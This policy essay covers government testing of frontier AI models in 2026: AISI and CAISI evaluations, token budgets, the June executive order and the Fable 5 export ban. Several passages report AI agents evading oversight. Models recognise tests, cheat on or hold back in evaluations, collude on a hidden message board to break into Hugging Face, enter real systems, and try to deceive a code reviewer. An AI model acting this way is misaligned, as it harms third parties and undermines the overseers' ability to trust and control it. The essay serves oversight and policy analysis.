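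Efficiency gains make the problem worse, because a developer who needs fewer chips is less likely to be noticed. Some proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine these proposals, because a secret project could fit into a smaller cluster than their designers assumed. Someone replying in the same discussion points out that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If the largest Claude models took several times 10^26 FLOP to train, matching them would still require a lot of hardware, even with better algorithms.

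Testing the best closed models shows what open-weight models will probably be able to do some months later. Suppose the lag is six months, and testers find in March that a new closed model can break into a common type of hospital software. If the developer delays the release or restricts access, the software's maker and the hospitals have until about September to repair it. Without the test, they might learn of the weakness from the first attack. Some opponents of testing conclude that a national rule only handicaps the companies that obey it, but this advance warning is useful even if the rule can't keep an ability out of the world for good.

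## What the British and American government testers do

AISI and CAISI have tested unreleased models for more than two years, although no law requires developers to take part. Their work is the best evidence of what a government can learn about a model before release and how much that depends on the developer's cooperation.

### Two institutes without legal powers

Britain set up AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had launched with £100 million. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister and is not an independent regulator. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of it as the world's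 best-funded government-backed AI body.

The US Department of Commerce created its own institute inside NIST at about the same time. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, far less than Britain's initial investment. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it CAISI in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI is still the more familiar name.

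Neither institute can require a company to submit a model for testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. NIST calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. It also gives CAISI a role in advancing American leadership in AI, which an inspector would not normally have.

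CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says that CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and that developers may give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI said it had done more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first agreements. Most of its detailed public reports are about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders know little about what it found in unreleased American models.

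AISI has similar arrangements. It extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access. Later that year, they jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

### AISI's test of GPT-5.5

In spring 2026 AISI published an evaluation of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks. AISI tests this ability with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. In a narrow task, the model must find a protected piece of data, usually by exploiting one or a few weaknesses. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete a long sequence of steps, as an intruder in a company's systems would. In both, the model works as an agent, running commands and acting on the results without human help.

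To compare models with people, AISI estimates how long a skilled human would need for each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. This length is the model's 80 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled human two hours, though the model may finish them much sooner. AISI calls such measures inexact, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

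GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, until then the strongest model on these tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of its ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks).

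The simulated network had no active defences, so the result shows that GPT-5.5 could work its way through a poorly protected company's network. It is weaker evidence about a bank with staff who watch for intruders and shut them out. Governments can still act on the result, because many hospitals and small firms have no such staff. AISI also found that skill at cyberattack was increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A developer can therefore produce a dangerous model without trying to, and a rule that applied only to models built for hacking would not cover it.

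A capability result like this does not identify a specific flaw to fix. Developers mostly make changes after tests of their safeguards and security. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. This is a benefit of voluntary testing, although the number alone does not show how serious the flaws were or how many the developers would have found on their own.

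### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI did not need permission to test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 because the company had published the weights. It could run the model on its own machines, for as long as it liked and under any conditions it chose. CAISI also had no pre-release deadline to meet, because the model was already out.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak. A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the questions or similar ones, but some of CAISI's benchmarks used questions that DeepSeek was unlikely to have seen. These included PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI did not publish, and a partly private set of abstract reasoning puzzles.

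V4 was roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. It did worse on several others in CAISI's set, including one of cyber skills, according to NIST. On CAISI's overall measure, V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, though it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The eight-month gap is between models, so it does not indicate how V4 compares with a human expert or whether it is dangerous.

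CAISI has some interest in finding that American models are ahead. Fixing the benchmarks in advance limits that bias but doesn't remove it, because CAISI still chose them. But CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less to use than other models of similar ability. In its 2025 evaluation, an American model had cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

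AISI's tests suggest a smaller gap in cyber skills, with V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performing like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The estimates differ partly because CAISI's covers several subjects. If two competent institutes can get answers as different as four and eight months, a law should not make a company's duties depend on a small difference in one score.

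CAISI has also commissioned tests from industry. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. CAISI chose the subject. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question but answered it anyway.

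Scale hopes DualChem will show how much "uplift" a model gives a novice, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. Correct answers are only indirect evidence of uplift. A more direct test would give the same laboratory problem to novices with and without the model and compare their results. CAISI is working on standards for such evaluations. On 24 November it released a draft for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

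### The computing power allowed per task

An agent working on a hard problem uses tokens as it reads, reasons and tries things. Testers limit how many tokens it can use, and the agent fails if it reaches the limit before it finds the answer. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised that limit and measured what changed.

The leading models' time horizon on AISI's narrow cyber tasks was about two hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours at 50 million. The models and tasks were the same, so a tester who stopped at the lower limit would have underestimated the length of task the models could complete by a factor of seven. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

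The lower limit affects hard tasks most. Models solved roughly 8 per cent of the cyber tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and none completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed limit therefore stops agents before they can finish the long tasks that matter most to a safety tester.

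The token limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests limited to 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper when the limit was 50 million. A trend 60 per cent steeper than AISI's estimate would double the horizon every 2.9 months, multiplying it by about 17 in a year instead of about six.

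Extra tokens helped most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it succeeds. Unfortunately for testers, these tasks include cyberattacks. On a benchmark of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

Higher token limits also make testing more expensive. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt costs up to $25 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and up to $500 with a limit of 50 million. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks, the number in one of AISI's comparisons, would cost at most $19,500 with the lower limit and $390,000 with the higher one. A frontier developer can easily pay the larger sum, but a government that wants to test dozens of models would have to plan for it, and it would be a significant expense for a start-up.

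AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how scores change as the budget rises. It is also trying to find the smallest budget at which a result is informative. If a model's score is still rising when the test ends, the score is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A regulator could require developers to report whether the score was still rising, which would be more useful than a single pass mark.

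### Short access, safeguards and models that recognise a test

Time limits make the budget problem worse. The June 2026 order gives the US government at most 30 days with a model. If an agent produced 100 tokens a second, an attempt that used 50 million tokens would take almost six days. Real attempts can be faster, because part of the total is text the model reads rather than writes, and testers can run many attempts at once. But they cannot split a single long attempt in which each step depends on the last. A task that needs a billion tokens might not fit into the 30 days.

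Developers may also keep improving a model while the government tests it. After AISI published its pre-release results for Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the model, which became the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. The earlier results were accurate for the version AISI tested but understated the newer version's capabilities. A testing rule has to specify which version counts and how large a change requires a new test.

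Testers need a version of the model with its safeguards off, to see what it can do, and one with them on, to see how well they work. AISI can have some developers' cyber filters turned off, and CAISI's agreements allow the same. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that gets past even the best-defended systems, so safeguards that withstand a test are reassuring only if the testers tried hard to break them.

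A model may also work out that it is being tested. AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this might behave better in a test than in use, or hide an ability.

Models also cheat on tests, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Finding a shortcut to the answer can raise a model's score above its real ability, while deliberately holding back lowers it. Testers have to read records of what the model did to detect either, and there may be far too many for people to read. AISI has released software to help with this, but evaluators who rely on AI to read the records have to trust a second model to read them correctly.

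Most of these problems, apart from cheating, make a model look safer than it is. The tasks are also getting too easy. AISI's researchers said in May that the latest models were beginning to exceed the limits of their cyber tests, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported.

### Reports and models held back in 2026

News reports in June 2026 said that CAISI had halted its public reports on AI models. If so, the halt was brief or incomplete, because AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI in July. The assessment found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skills.

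Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of the attacks a model can carry out could help criminals, and developers and security agencies can still use unpublished results. But if CAISI publishes nothing about a model, a customer cannot tell whether it found no problem, found one that the developer fixed, or never tested the model. A regular summary without technical details would give customers that information at little risk.

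AISI had trouble getting models at all. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and announced that only a set of American organisations could use it.

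The administration reversed its position within 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

The American request had a sensible purpose, since a government that learns of a new means of attack will want to protect its own systems first. But testing one after the other takes longer than testing at the same time. If US agencies use all 30 days and the developer then releases the model, AISI has no time to test it first. The world also loses a second opinion from an institute with different tests and no duty to promote American companies.

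A British law could require companies to show AISI any frontier model they want to offer in Britain. That would help if a developer was unwilling to share its model, but not if the US government forbade it to. The developer could still delay or skip the British release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that AISI can no longer take early access for granted, and suggest that it also support British testing companies and do more research on verification. Both are useful, but neither would let the British government find out what an unreleased American model can do.

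### Break-ins during testing

The worst incidents of 2026 happened before release or under conditions that ordinary users never get. The White House completed its testing framework only weeks after AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on their own message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

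Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cyber tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

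AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in its own testing. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI gave several models a cyber challenge, with internet access and with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

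Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to the agent by permitted means. However, Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it could have solved the challenge by those means.

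AISI noticed the activity through general security monitoring and stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had considered open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It has promised tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. The incident shows that a dangerous model is not necessarily safe once a government has it, so a law that sends models to official testers should set security standards for the testers too.

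### Testing before internal use

A model can do harm as soon as it can run commands on a computer with a route to the outside world. That may be months before release, while the developer is still training it, measuring its abilities or letting staff use it for their own research. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Such a test would also miss a model that the developer never releases.

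Regulators therefore need some control over earlier stages. European and Californian law already covers some of this period, but neither requires a government test before staff start using a model. AISI published its priorities in October 2026. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes guidance on problems that arise while developers train and evaluate their models. AISI has no power to enforce that guidance.

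Fully examining every unfinished version would be impractical, because a developer saves many versions during training and discards most of them. It would also be risky, since testing a model for dangerous skills means letting it use them. It is more practical to widen access in stages. The developer starts with short automated tests on machines with no internet connection. If these reveal strong cyber skills, it improves its monitoring and isolation before giving the model harder tasks or wider access. The model would need another review before employees could use it for ordinary work, and again before release. In November OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind, with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

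At the early stages, outsiders could check that the isolation works, that somebody is watching the agents, and that the developer stops when a test goes wrong, without having to run every test themselves. They would need to be present throughout development, or at least able to arrive at short notice. An official who receives a finished model 30 days before release cannot make any of these checks.

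### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have started to let private evaluators work inside them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ somewhat:

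| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Freedom to publish | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Evaluators publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

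METR's access at Anthropic looks broader, because an evaluator who sees what an employee sees can notice problems that nobody thought to include in an agreed scope. OpenAI uses more outside organisations with different methods, so it depends less on the judgement of one. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The value of either arrangement depends on how the companies use their power to redact. Readers cannot judge a redaction without seeing the redacted text, so an evaluator should at least be free to disclose that it disagrees with one.

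Private evaluators embedded in a company can see how it uses its models internally, which government testers with a copy of a finished model cannot. But these evaluators usually lack the classified knowledge needed to judge some weapons risks. The two groups would work best together, provided the evaluators were allowed to tell AISI or CAISI what they saw.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank examiner works for the state and has a legal right to be there, while METR needs Anthropic's permission. Companies still choose their own assessors, as the Federation of American Scientists complained in September. Proposals to license private evaluators are partly meant to solve this problem.

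The field is also very small. METR works inside both companies and investigated OpenAI's July incident, and AISI intends to work with METR on AISI's own independent review. This gives METR a rare view across the industry, but it also means that a mistake in METR's methods, or a reluctance to offend the companies that give it access, could affect much of the outside evidence on frontier models.

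## The US response to Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Trump had rescinded Biden's reporting rules at the start of his second term, but within two months of the announcement he ordered officials to set up tests of such models before release. Ten days after the order, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two such models.

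### What Mythos Preview could do

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as reading private files or running commands. Finding one in well-tested software usually takes a skilled person, and turning it into a working attack takes more skill, but Mythos Preview could do both. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that AISI found the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with some reliability.

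Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected companies and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government, so that they could repair their systems first. AISI's result is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the danger, although some people dismissed the limited release as a publicity stunt.

Anthropic's restraint could gain only a little time, because OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities. Ball and Frazier describe the underlying problem as a widening gap in knowledge. Developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the hospitals, local governments and small firms that will have to defend themselves against it.

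The announcement alarmed officials who had wanted few rules, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). When CAISI announced its new testing agreements on 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change in the administration's approach. Cyber risk probably moved the White House more than earlier warnings about AI had because a government that knows about a flaw in advance can patch its own computers before anyone attacks them.

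### The president's power to require tests

In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a "review system" in which developers would give the government first access to new models. The administration issued no order that month, and Just Security describes it as dithering over whether to release one. The version Trump eventually signed made participation voluntary.

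Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Frazier had argued on 5 May that the president probably lacked the power to do more. They thought courts would probably reject the stretched readings of the Communications Act of 1934 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that this would require. They also considered the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used in 2023. Its first title lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts, its third pays for the production of critical goods, and its seventh lets officials collect information from companies, mainly to find weak points in the industries that national defence relies on. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could use any of these titles to make a company hand over a model for testing.

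Ball and Frazier's argument is persuasive about making developers hand over a model, but less so about making them hand over test results. Biden's order demanded only reports, and the Commerce Department did collect some. A president may therefore be able to demand the results of a developer's own tests without being able to require government testing. Ball and Frazier called their review preliminary, and it left out export control law, which the administration used five weeks later to take two models off the market.

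They proposed a voluntary two- or three-week period for CAISI to test a model before its general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. CISA's director could then use an existing emergency fund to help states, cities and companies find and fix their weaknesses. But the director would first have to conclude that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, which may be hard to establish from a test score alone.

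Ball and Frazier expected developers to agree because refusing could be embarrassing. They suggested that if a company released a powerful hacking model days before an election, losing candidates might blame the company for the result. That risk gives well-known companies a real incentive to agree, but the incentive is much weaker for a developer that few people have heard of.

### Section 3 of the June order

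Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others.

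Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and sends it to a group of banks and power companies on 31 March. If they need six weeks to find and fix their weaknesses, the public would get the model in mid-May. The order does not limit the time between the partners' access and public release, so a company that takes part may agree to a delay much longer than 30 days.

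Section 3 also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But this clause applies only to section 3, and a later clause preserves government departments' existing powers under other laws.

Unlike Biden's order, Trump's has no compute threshold. Whether a model is covered depends only on how good it is at cyberattacks, so the order could cover a small, efficiently trained model and leave out an enormous one. It could also leave out a model that would be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

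Officials cannot tell whether a model is covered until somebody tests it, so the order relies on developers to come forward. The Congressional Research Service warned that this approach could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also said that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems an attractive target for attackers.

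### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents. According to the non-profit Protect Democracy's lawsuit, *Complaint* (2026), an official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but told reporters that this did not mean the White House would broadcast it to everyone. The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details.

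Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It limits which employees can use a model during the 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. These precautions are sensible, given that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Reviewing a model that late makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, but it cannot prevent accidents during development.

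The framework excludes open models, although these most need testing before release. The exclusion can be defended on practical grounds, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, their developers are unlikely to volunteer for testing by American intelligence, and tests of stronger closed models already give some warning of what open ones will soon do. But these grounds don't justify excluding an American company that is about to publish the weights of a very capable model.

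It is unclear which companies have joined, and attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say who was taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The government worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both cases came before the framework was complete, so they are evidence that developers will cooperate but not that the framework works.

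On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, and it sued on 1 September. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published the framework. The government soon released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Around the start of November, the administration declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore has no results with which to judge the programme.

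There is also some doubt about who controls the testers. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some coordination is natural, since the order gives several White House officials a role in the process. But CAISI's findings are more credible if the people who write them do not answer to officials with a political interest in the result.

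### The case for and against a secret threshold

A classified capability threshold has two advantages over a published compute threshold. It is based on a model's dangerous capabilities, so it can cover a model such as DeepSeek-R1 that was trained with relatively little compute. It is also harder to cheat, because a developer that has never seen the test questions cannot easily train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold. Keeping the questions secret also avoids giving criminals a list of the attacks that the government considers most dangerous.

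The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. A large company can manage the uncertainty by asking the NSA early in development, but it is a more serious problem for a start-up that has to tell investors when its first product will go on sale. Foreign developers may be unwilling to ask, because they would have to show an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

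Outsiders cannot check the NSA's decisions either, and those decisions may depend heavily on how it runs the tests. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget raised the same models' time horizon from about two hours to about 14. If the NSA's secret threshold were eight hours, those models would be covered only when tested with the larger budget.

Luck can also affect whether a model near the threshold is covered. If a test had 100 separate tasks and a model needed 50 successes to be covered, a model with a 45 per cent chance of success on each task would still be covered about 18 per cent of the time. Outside experts could spot this kind of problem if they knew how the NSA ran the test, and could recommend more tasks or repeated attempts.

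Secrecy about the framework is harder to defend than secrecy about the benchmark. Protect Democracy wants to know who takes part, on what terms, and how the government chooses the partners who get early access. Publishing this would not help anyone cheat on the benchmark, and the group does not ask for the classified questions or thresholds. The NSA could also disclose the general kind of ability it measures, how much computing it allows, and how many models it examines and designates each year. A developer would then know roughly where it stood without seeing the questions.

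The present arrangement favours companies that took part in the discussions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) feared that the US government was quietly deciding which companies got a head start. Small firms may be exempt from testing because their models are not advanced enough, but they can still lose business if a rival becomes a trusted partner and gets a powerful model months before they do.

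An October proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would correct some of these problems without declassifying the benchmark. It addresses the NSA director's double role of setting the threshold and deciding which models meet it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of working with the relevant agencies. Because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

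This would be an improvement, because a second team with security clearance could catch errors in the test and a power company could find out why it had not received early access. But the research centres depend on government funding, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The centres are better suited to finding technical mistakes than to resisting political pressure, and the public would still have to trust people it could not question.

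### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the framework existed. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

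At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Protect Democracy says this happened within ninety minutes.

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security notes that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration imposed one under a different law.

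Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the legal basis was novel and uncertain. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban applied to foreigners from every country. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

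Neither clearly establishes that answering a foreigner's question is an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This could apply to a foreign employee who handles the model's weights, but an ordinary user only receives answers and never sees the weights or the source code. Under the department's own earlier rules, potential access to technology was not a release of it, and cloud computing was a service outside export controls.

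The government could reply that a foreign company might copy much of the model by distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to working backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code. Programmers can sometimes do this, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build a cyberweapon. But this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing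 law did not cover it. The case for controlling the weights is therefore fairly strong, and much stronger than the case for banning every foreign customer.

### A disputed jailbreak

The letter did not explain the security concern. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, later gave the administration's account. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could get past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

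The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

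Later tests supported Anthropic's account. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), from scholars at Fudan University, points out that the affair threatened the company's reputation for safety shortly before a possible stock market listing. But other researchers have access to the models and can repeat the comparison, and the government has not published evidence against Anthropic's result.

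The ban also had drawbacks for security. Rozenshtein noted that restricting Anthropic's foreign employees could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem away from the model. Just Security reported that allied countries were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The ban made Anthropic cut off allied governments a week after Trump had told US national security agencies to make sure that no supplier could cut off AI systems they relied on.

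Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, though this doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith, since Amazon's report covered only Fable. Given these suspicions, the lack of a published standard was especially damaging, because nobody could compare the decision with a rule.

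### How access returned

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards too, that counts against the original ban.

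Lutnick explained publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers could learn almost nothing from this about how to avoid a ban.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to help with the tests, and computing power for research. It had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway, but it had just lost its best product for more than two weeks and was not in a strong position to refuse. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. Ropes & Gray had warned at the start of June that companies could come to feel obliged to accept voluntary review, and the directive gave them a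 much stronger reason to accept it.

### Whether a settled process would have prevented the ban

Requiring a test before release would not have been enough, because Fable had already been tested. In the weeks before launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government banned the model three days after its release because of a narrower flaw that somebody else had found.

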